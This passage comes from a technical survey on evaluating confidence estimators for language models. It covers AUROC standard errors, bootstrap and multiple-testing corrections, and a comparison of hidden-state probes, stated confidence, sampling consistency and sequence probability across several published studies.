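*Q*₁ is the chance that two random right answers both score higher than one random wrong answer, and *Q*₂ is the chance that one random right answer scores higher than two random wrong ones. At *A* = 0.75, *Q*₁ is 0.600, *Q*₂ is 0.643 and *A*² is 0.5625. With 50 answers of each kind, the numerator is 0.1875 + 49 × 0.0375 + 49 × 0.0804, or about 5.96. Dividing by 2,500 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.049.

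| Right answers | Wrong answers | Standard error at AUROC 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0.049 |
| 500 | 500 | 0.015 |
| 900 | 100 | 0.022 |
| 960 | 40 | 0.032 |
| 990 | 10 | 0.062 |

The last four rows all have 1,000 answers. The standard error is twice as large at 96% accuracy as at 50%, and 1,000 answers at 99% accuracy are less informative than 100 answers split evenly between correct and incorrect.

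Two estimators that score the same answers tend to make similar mistakes, which makes their difference more precise. With standard errors SE₁ and SE₂ and a correlation *r* between the two AUROCs,

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_1^2+\mathrm{SE}_2^2-2r\,\mathrm{SE}_1\mathrm{SE}_2}$$

If *r* is 0.6, the standard error of the difference is 0.044 with 50 answers of each kind and 0.014 with 500. A true difference of 0.05 would be hard to distinguish from noise in the smaller test but clear in the larger one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.03, the evaluator needs about 820 answers of each kind.

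Many results for subfields are weak by this standard. Each of the six common specialties in Testoni and Calixto's study has 145 questions. A model with 85% accuracy gets about 22 of them wrong, so even an AUROC of 0.85 has a standard error of 0.035 and a 95% interval of about ±0.07. They shuffled each question's answer options four times, which reduces noise from option order but doesn't add questions.

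Tao and colleagues studied sample size by drawing random subsets of MMLU-Pro, and concluded that half the benchmark is enough for results close to those from the full set. The experiment shows how well a subset reproduces that benchmark's score, but it understates the uncertainty about new questions, because subsets of one fixed set become more alike as they grow and are identical at 100%.

### From one cell to a general claim

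For one cell, a paired bootstrap gives an interval for the difference between two estimators without the assumptions behind the formula:

1. Draw as many questions as the test set has, at random and with replacement.
2. Keep each question's label and all its scores together.
3. Compute both AUROCs on this sample and subtract one from the other.
4. Repeat a few thousand times and take the middle 95% of the differences.

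If the test has several responses or variants per question, or several questions about one person or document, the evaluator should draw whole groups of these related items. This procedure treats a trained probe as fixed. Retraining the probe on several subsets of the training data shows how much of its lead depends on the particular training set.

A confidence interval computed by resampling questions applies only to the models and datasets in the study. Suppose a probe's AUROC lead over a text classifier, averaged within each of four model families, is 0.05, 0.04, 0.06 and −0.01 (invented figures). The mean is 0.035. With thousands of questions, resampling them might give an interval of 0.03 to 0.04, but a 95% interval based on the variation between families runs from −0.01 to 0.08. The study therefore hasn't shown that the probe leads across model families in general.

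In a larger grid, the evaluator can resample families and datasets as well as questions. With only four or five families, the resulting intervals are rough, so each family's result should appear beside the average. A leave-one-family-out check repeats the analysis without each family in turn. In the example, the mean lead ranges from 0.027 to 0.050 across these repeats, so removing any single family does not reverse it.

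The same check weakens a finding from Tao and colleagues' tables, that token scores beat hedging when reasoning is on. The finding holds for six of the eight Qwen3 models, but the little evidence from other models is mixed. The token score beats hedging by about 0.04 for two Phi-4 reasoning models and trails it by 0.11 for Grok 3 mini.

Large grids also produce differences by chance. Five estimators make ten pairs, so 32 cells give 320 comparisons. If no real differences existed, about 16 would be significant at the 5% level. The best protection is to name one main comparison in advance. For the rest, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false discoveries. It sorts the *m* p-values from lowest to highest, finds the largest *k* for which the *k*th p-value is at most 0.05 × *k*/*m*, and treats the first *k* as significant.

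For p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.028, 0.041 and 0.20, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so three differences count as discoveries instead of the four that fall below 0.05. Xia and colleagues used this correction, with bootstrap intervals that account for repeated measurements, to test how their measures relate to one another.

Holm's method is a stricter alternative that limits the chance of even one false positive. Testoni and Calixto report a p-value of 0.03 for the small Llama model's lead in AUROC and 0.05 for a difference in calibration between two larger models. With just these two tests, Holm's method would require the lower p-value to be at most 0.025, so neither difference would be significant.

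### From open models to closed ones

Outsiders can't run probes on closed models, so any claim about how probes perform on them has to rest on results from open models. Open and closed models are fairly close in ability. The research organization Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index, the best open-weight model trailed the best closed one by an average of 8 points (90% interval 7 to 11) from January to late May 2026, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

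Measured in time, open models lagged closed ones by an average of four months. Here, an open model counts as having caught up if it beats the closed one in at least 5% of paired bootstrap samples. If it instead had to have the higher index score, the lag would be six months. Epoch AI warns that the true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and companies don't always release their best models. The lag also depends on the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gives about seven months for a test of reasoning about furniture assembly.

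Confidence studies often use much weaker models than the best open ones. The first version of Mistral 7B scores 111 on the index, compared with 158 for GPT-5.5, so a probe result on a model of that kind has to cross a gap of 47 points. An evaluator who wants to draw conclusions about closed models should include stronger open models and match them with closed ones. The index suggests these pairs, although its intervals are several points wide:

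| Open-weight model | Index | Closed model | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 | Gemini 3 Flash | 150.9 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B Thinking (July 2025) | 145.8 | GPT-5 mini | 145.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 140.8 | Gemini 2.5 Flash (June 2025) | 140.4 |

Similar ability doesn't guarantee similar confidence scores. Testoni and Calixto also ran semantic entropy on GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini. Accuracy and calibration were good, but AUROC was surprisingly poor, sometimes lower than that of smaller open models.

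Black-box methods run on both groups, so they can serve as a bridge:

1. Run verbalized confidence, sampling consistency and a supervised text classifier on every model, open and closed, with the same questions, grader and label budget. Use sampling settings that all the interfaces allow.
2. On the open models, also train probes and record their lead over the text classifier.
3. Check whether the black-box results predict that lead. Leave out one open family at a time, predict its lead from the other families, and compare the prediction with the measured value.
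4. Check whether the lead grows or shrinks as open models become more capable.
5. Make a prediction for a closed model only if the third step worked and the model's black-box results fall within the range of the open ones.

Such a prediction needs a wider interval than an average does. In the example with four families, the interval for the mean lead ran from −0.01 to 0.08, while the interval for one new family runs from −0.08 to 0.15. Even this wider interval assumes that the closed model resembles a random draw from the same population as the open ones.

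Running sampling consistency or stated confidence on both the open and closed models is more informative when the results differ than when they match. If either method behaves very differently on the closed model, there is little reason to expect the probe's lead to carry over. If the methods behave similarly on both models, the hidden states could still differ, and only the developer, or someone the developer gives access to, can test the probe directly.

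## What published comparisons across access levels show

Most evidence on how access levels compare comes from open models. Four published comparisons together cover all the main kinds of estimator, and each departs from the protocol in different places.

In *Factual Confidence of LLMs*, Mahaut, Aina and colleagues (2024) set out to build a framework for fair comparison and tested hidden-state probes against four kinds of untrained estimator. The LM-Polygraph benchmark from Vashurin and colleagues covers the most methods and tasks. In *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*, Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025) compared stated confidence, sequence probability, sampling and a combined method called CoCoA on one small model. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (July 2026) compared probes with the stated confidence of five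 open models.

| Check | Mahaut and colleagues | Vashurin and colleagues | Hobelsberger and colleagues | *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Text, token probabilities and hidden states on the same models | The same three, but stated confidence ran on different models | Text and token probabilities | Text and hidden states |
| Labels | About 54,000 or 11,000 for probes, none for the rest | None for ranking; one shared calibration set | None, but scores rescaled on the test set | About 1,080 for probes, none for stated confidence |
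| Computation | Not matched; consistency used ten samples | Rated, not matched | 1 to 11 responses, not matched | Matched before and after the answer |
| Same answer | Yes, but the question task leaves the answer out of most scores | Not between stated confidence and token scores | Only for sequence probability and CoCoA | Yes |
| Grader | None needed for statements; PopQA's accepted answers for questions | AlignScore, COMET or accuracy; GPT-4 for claims | Reference answers, by an unstated rule | Match with the reference answer |
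| Transfer | Probes only | None | None | Before-answer probes only |
| Model families | Two | Two for most token-probability tests, more for biographies | One | Three |

None of the four studies gives estimators at different access levels the same labels. In the two that include probes, only the probes had labels, and the other two have no estimator trained to predict correctness.

### Probes and the labels behind them

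Mahaut and colleagues tested Falcon models with 7 and 40 billion parameters, Mistral 7B and the larger Mixtral, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. In their first task, every method scored statements such as "Victor Hugo was born in France". The statements came from T-REx, a collection of facts from Wikipedia, and they made half of them false by replacing the object, such as "France", with another of the same kind. In the second task, the methods had to predict from a PopQA question whether the model would answer it correctly.

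The probe, a small neural network that read the 24th layer of each model, scored highest on both tasks for all eight models. On statements, its AUPRC was between 0.87 and 0.96, compared with 0.5 for guessing, for the seven models with published figures. It beat sequence probability by 0.3 on average, and only the stated confidence of the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B came within 0.1 of the probe. On questions, most of the other methods did no better than chance.

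Mahaut and colleagues acknowledge that the supervised probe's training "clearly puts it at an advantage" over methods that had none. They also describe an earlier unsupervised probe that could be used to separate the effect of training on labels from the effect of access to hidden states. It reads hidden states without correctness labels and reportedly does only slightly worse than supervised probes. They grouped it with the trained probes and did not run it separately, so their results don't show how much of the lead remains without labels.

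The question task's second problem is that it scores confidence before the model answers. Its sequence probability is the average log-probability of the question's tokens, so it measures how predictable the question is and ignores the answer. The model also had to state its confidence, or say whether it knew the answer, before answering. These are legitimate before-answer scores, but their poor results are weak evidence about the usual versions, which score a finished answer.

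The two tasks also differ in chance AUPRC, which is 0.5 for judging statements and between 0.11 and 0.27 for predicting the model's own correctness on questions, depending on the model's accuracy. Mahaut and colleagues conclude that the second task is harder, partly because the best probe's AUPRC was about 0.1 lower on it, but that gap has no clear meaning when the chance levels differ.

*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* makes a closer comparison. The probe reads the hidden state at the last token of the prompt that asks for a confidence, just before the model writes its number. Both scores therefore describe the same answer in the same context. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral Nemo 12B and three Qwen3 models, with three datasets in each of three domains. This table shows how much better the probe did than the stated confidence:

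| Domain | AUROC gain before the answer | AUROC gain after it | ECE reduction before the answer | ECE reduction after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Logic | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Mathematics | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.06 |

Each probe had about 1,080 labelled examples, including about 108 for choosing the layer. The paper describes its sample of 1,800 as per domain in one place and per dataset in another. No labelled examples were used for the stated confidence, not even to recalibrate it. This difference in labels matters most for ECE. When Xi and colleagues recalibrated stated confidence on labels from TriviaQA, it became as well calibrated on that dataset as their probe.

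The choice of test questions probably also increased the gap in ECE. The paper selected questions so that neither right nor wrong answers made up more than 65% of a dataset. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and always states 90%. Its ECE is zero on the full dataset, but 0.25 on a selection where it is right 65% of the time. A probe trained on the same selection learns the lower accuracy and avoids this error. AUROC doesn't depend on the share of right answers in this way, so the AUROC gains are better evidence for probes.

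Those gains could still come largely from labels. The text-only classifier from Pedapati and colleagues, which used 1,000 labels and some extra features, beat untrained text-only methods by about 0.07. If a similar classifier did as well here, it would match the probe in mathematics and trail it by 0.03 on facts and 0.08 on logic. Nobody has run that test on these models, so the calculation is only a rough guide. When Subhnil and colleagues trained a text classifier and a probe on the same mathematics labels, the probe led by about 0.035.

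The number of labels also affects which kind of probe works. With 600 training examples, *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* reports ECEs of 0.10 to 0.28 for logistic regression and 0.33 to 0.48 for small neural networks. Mahaut and colleagues succeeded with a neural network, but trained it on at least eighteen times as many examples.

### Probes with few labels and new datasets

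The distillation in the 2026 paper improves before-answer probes. One probe, the teacher, learns to predict correctness from the hidden state after the answer. A second probe gets only the state before the answer and learns to reproduce the teacher's scores. On factual questions, this raised the AUROC of the before-answer score from 0.696 to 0.731, compared with 0.756 for the teacher. The teacher's score takes 2.2 to 2.5 times as much computation because the model has to answer first.

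The paper also claims that distilled probes are better than ordinary ones with as few as 25 labelled examples. But the teacher trained on the full set of labels, so the distilled probe used far more than 25. The next table gives average ECEs over the five models and three domains, for scores computed before the answer. The right-hand column shows the results when the probes were tested on a dataset they weren't trained on, within the same domain.

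| Score | ECE, same dataset | ECE, new dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Probe, 25 labels | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Probe, 500 labels | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Distilled probe, 25 examples and a fully trained teacher | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Distilled probe, 500 examples and a fully trained teacher | **0.19** | **0.27** |

(Stated confidence involves no training, so the same average stands in both columns.)

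An ordinary probe with 500 labels outperformed a distilled probe with 25 examples, even though the distilled probe's teacher had used more than 500 labels. Distillation seems to help when both probes use the full set of labels, as in the AUROCs for factual questions. In that case, the benefit comes from the after-answer hidden states used in training, which should be listed on the budget sheet along with the labels.

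On a new dataset, most of the probe's advantage in calibration disappeared. With 500 labels, its lead over stated confidence fell from about 0.12 to 0.04, and with 25 labels it did worse than stated confidence. Distillation gave no consistent benefit across domains, such as from facts to mathematics. The comparison with stated confidence is approximate because the averages come from different experiments in the paper.

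Mahaut and colleagues found a similar decline in ranking. They turned PopQA questions into true and false statements and scored them with probes trained on T-REx. AUPRC fell by 0.15 to 0.31, leaving it between 0.59 and 0.81, where chance is 0.5. They report this test only for the probes, so we can't tell whether a probe was still the best choice on the new statements. The probe for the instruction-tuned Falcon 7B scored 0.59, and stated confidence might well have beaten it.

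Changing the wording or language lowered scores less. AUPRC stayed almost the same when Mahaut and colleagues paraphrased the inputs. Probes trained on English statements scored 0.73 to 0.91 on French translations and 0.61 to 0.91 on Polish ones. The translations still used T-REx facts with the same kinds of false object, so they were an easier test than a new dataset.

### What "white-box" covers in the LM-Polygraph benchmark

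The benchmark's eleven tasks are four question sets, two translation sets, one summarization set (XSum) and fact-checking of generated biographies in four languages. Vashurin and colleagues ran the methods they call white-box on base versions of Mistral 7B and Stable LM 2 12B on every task except the biographies. The table gives prediction-rejection ratios for Mistral, where a random order scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1.

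| Estimator | What it needs | CoQA | TriviaQA | MMLU | GSM8K | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | Token probabilities | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | Token probabilities | 0.29 | 0.61 | **0.48** | **0.53** | 0.06 |
| SAR | Token probabilities, samples | 0.32 | **0.67** | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| DegMat | Text, samples | **0.35** | **0.67** | 0.41 | 0.34 | **0.30** |
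| P(True) | Token probabilities | −0.06 | −0.12 | 0.07 | 0.00 | −0.19 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Hidden states, training examples | −0.04 | −0.14 | −0.04 | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| HUQ | Hidden states, token probabilities, training examples | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.48 | −0.35 |

DegMat averages the similarity between every pair of sampled answers, here as judged by an entailment model. SAR gives more weight to tokens that matter to the meaning and to samples that resemble the others. Mahalanobis distance measures how far a hidden state is from those of the training examples.

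White-box methods include some of the best and some of the worst. For Mistral, sequence probability, claim-conditioned probability and SAR all averaged 0.48 over the four question sets, while the best text-only method, which measures word overlap between samples, averaged 0.46. For Stable LM, the best white-box score was 0.43 and the best text-only score was 0.42. Token probabilities gave almost no advantage in ranking, although sequence probability needs only one response and the text-only methods need several.

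Hidden states contributed even less. On CoQA, TriviaQA and MMLU, the hybrid method HUQ was within 0.01 of perplexity for both models. It was clearly better than perplexity only on GSM8K, by 0.17 for Mistral and 0.07 for Stable LM. But none of these methods was trained on answers labeled right or wrong. Distance from the training examples shows whether an input is unusual, not whether the answer is correct. So the benchmark gives no evidence for or against supervised probes, though its white-box class would include them.

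The best method also depended on the task. On MMLU, where answers are single letters, sequence probability and claim-conditioned probability beat the sampling methods for both models. On summaries, sampling methods did best. For individual claims in biographies, claim-conditioned probability ranked first or tied for first in all five model-language pairs, with AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.74, compared with 0.51 to 0.65 for sequence probability. That test did not include sampling methods, because a second biography may not mention the same claims.

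The benchmark includes stated confidence only in its other class, which Vashurin and colleagues tested on the instruction-tuned versions of the two models and on GPT-4o mini, with different prompts. These differences make scores hard to compare across the two classes. For Mistral, sequence probability averaged 0.48 across CoQA, TriviaQA and MMLU on the base model, while the best form of stated confidence averaged 0.31 on the tuned one, a gap of 0.17. DegMat ran on both versions and fell from 0.48 to 0.34, so most of that gap could come from the change of model and prompt. On the tuned model, stated confidence was only 0.03 behind DegMat.

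For GPT-4o mini, the best sampling methods averaged 0.42 and the best stated-confidence method averaged 0.40. On MMLU alone, stated confidence did better, scoring 0.44 compared with 0.32 for sampling.

The choice of grader changed the order in translation. COMET is a model that rates translations, while AlignScore checks whether two texts agree in meaning. These are the ratios for Mistral's German–English translations:

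| Estimator | Graded by COMET | Graded by AlignScore |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| SAR | **0.48** | 0.18 |
| DegMat, similarity from word overlap | 0.43 | 0.12 |
| DegMat, similarity from an entailment model | 0.34 | **0.29** |

The two versions of DegMat swap ranks when only the grader changes, and the same happened with Stable LM. AlignScore and the entailment model do similar jobs, so they may make similar mistakes, which would inflate the entailment version's score. AlignScore may also detect errors of meaning that COMET misses, in which case the entailment version's lead is justified. Human ratings of the same translations could show which explanation is right. AlignScore was also the grader for CoQA and TriviaQA, the two question sets where the entailment version did best.

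### What extra samples add to sequence probability

CoCoA, first proposed in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs through Minimum Bayes Risk*, multiplies two kinds of uncertainty. Hobelsberger and colleagues computed it for an answer *y* as

$$U(y \mid x) = -\log P(y \mid x)\;\times\;\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\bigl(1-s(y,y^{(i)})\bigr)$$

where *s* is the similarity between the answer and one of *M* other samples, as judged by an entailment model. An answer with probability 0.6 and an average similarity of 0.8 gets 0.51 × 0.2, or about 0.10. One with probability 0.9 and an average similarity of only 0.1 gets 0.11 × 0.9, which is also about 0.10. Uncertainty is high only when both parts are high. If all the samples agree with the answer, the score is zero, however improbable the answer was.

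CoCoA used ten samples besides the answer, so it took about eleven times as much generation as sequence probability, plus ten comparisons by the entailment model. The target model was Llama 3.2 3B. BoolQ has yes-or-no questions, and SQuAD 2.0 has questions about a passage. The first row of the table gives responses per question, and the other rows give AUROCs.

| | Stated confidence | Stated confidence with agreement | Sampling consistency | Sequence probability | CoCoA |
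|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 11 |
| BoolQ | 0.646 | 0.636 | – | 0.673 | **0.687** |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.573 | 0.746 | 0.758 | 0.836 | **0.844** |
| TriviaQA | 0.700 | 0.690 | 0.793 | **0.841** | **0.841** |
| GSM8K | 0.548 | 0.736 | – | **0.838** | 0.786 |

Hobelsberger and colleagues conclude that CoCoA is the most reliable method overall, but the table doesn't support this for ranking, where sequence probability averages 0.80 and CoCoA 0.79. CoCoA's leads on BoolQ and SQuAD are well within the noise for tests of 310 to 500 questions, while its 0.05 deficit on GSM8K is probably real.

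Their case for CoCoA rests more on calibration, where it had the lowest ECE on SQuAD (0.062) and GSM8K (0.081). But they mapped CoCoA and sequence probability to the 0–1 range using the lowest value and the 98th percentile of the test scores, so a different set of test questions would change both the scale and the ECE. Fitting the same recalibration method to each estimator on held-out answers would make the comparison fairer.

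Some of the other ECEs can't be right as printed. ECE averages the absolute gaps between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, so it can't be smaller than the gap between overall accuracy and mean confidence. On GSM8K, the five-response version of stated confidence has an accuracy of 0.781 and a mean confidence of 0.470, so its ECE should be at least 0.311, but the published value is 0.145. A variant of this method on GSM8K and both forms of sampling consistency on SQuAD have the same problem. Unless the mean confidences were computed from different scores than the ECEs, the reported improvement in calibration on GSM8K from repeated sampling is unreliable.

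The five-response version is also closer to sampling than its name suggests. Its score is the total confidence of the replies that agree with the majority, divided by the total confidence of all five. If all five replies answer 1869 with 10% confidence each, the score is 1. Its higher AUROCs on SQuAD and GSM8K therefore come mainly from agreement among the replies.

The methods also scored different answers. On TriviaQA, 61% of the answers scored by sequence probability were correct, compared with about 50% of those scored by stated confidence and sampling consistency. Only the comparison between sequence probability and CoCoA is close to fair, because both score the same responses.

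The benchmark from Vashurin and colleagues, which grouped all the outputs of the two base models by length and graded them with AlignScore, suggests that longer answers make samples more useful.

| Estimator | 1–2 characters | 25–85 characters | 211–1,000 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | **0.71** | 0.57 | 0.26 |
| SAR | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| DegMat with an entailment model | 0.64 | **0.71** | **0.63** |

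These groups differ in more than length. The shortest outputs must be mostly option letters from MMLU, while the longer ones include summaries, translations and worked mathematics. AlignScore may also favour DegMat, as it does in translation. Even so, SAR scores twice as high as sequence probability on the longest outputs, and that gap is large enough to justify testing sampling-based estimators on any task with long answers.

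### Where the rankings agree and conflict

The studies agree on three points. First, trained probes beat stated confidence when the test questions resembled the training questions, for all eight models in one study and in all three domains of another. Second, extra samples added little to sequence probability on short answers. Third, methods that ask the model about itself work better on models that follow instructions well. Mahaut and colleagues found that, on statements, these methods worked better on every tuned model than on its base version. In the LM-Polygraph benchmark, the best form of stated confidence scored 0.40 for GPT-4o mini, 0.31 for tuned Mistral and 0.25 for tuned Stable LM.

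When published comparisons conflict, they usually also differ in protocol. A possible cause of a conflict counts as tested here only if some experiment changed it while keeping the rest the same.

| Conflict | Possible cause | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence beats sequence probability for the tuned models of Mahaut and colleagues, but loses to it for Hobelsberger and colleagues | The first study scores a supplied statement, the second the model's own answer | Partly tested: Kim and Kang changed only the scoring context, and the winner changed in 8 of 20 cells |
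| The probability of "Yes" is useful for Mahaut and colleagues, but P(True) is no better than random for Vashurin and colleagues | The second study used base models | Tested in the first study, which paired base and tuned models |
| On TriviaQA, sampling beats sequence probability for Vashurin and colleagues and loses to it for Hobelsberger and colleagues | The second study's two methods scored different answers | Untested |
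| Samples help on most tasks, but CoCoA does worse than sequence probability on GSM8K | Entailment models may compare mathematical solutions badly | Partly tested, for DegMat only |
| Probes lead in two studies, but agreement among samples had a better Brier score for Ghosh and colleagues | Fewer labels, a different training target and a common recalibration | Untested |

Another possible reason P(True) failed, according to Vashurin and colleagues, is that their models were too small to estimate their own uncertainty. Their results give some support to a lack of instruction tuning as the reason instead. On TriviaQA, a text-only version of P(True), which counts how often the model answers "True", scored 0.35 with tuned Mistral, whereas the original scored −0.12 with the base model, which is the same size. The two versions of P(True) also differ, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect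 of tuning.

On GSM8K, DegMat's ratio rose from 0.34 to 0.42 for Mistral and from 0.27 to 0.36 for Stable LM when Vashurin and colleagues replaced its entailment model with word overlap. CoCoA also relies on an entailment model, so the same change might help it. Another option would be to compare only the final numbers, since two correct solutions can share little other text.

The disagreement over probes is the hardest to resolve, because the studies differed in the number of labels, the training target and the recalibration. Mahaut and colleagues had at least 11,000 labels for each task, while Ghosh and colleagues had 300 per probe. An experiment could test whether the number of labels explains the disagreement by training probes on 300, 1,000 and 10,000 correctness labels and comparing them with ten-sample agreement on the same questions.
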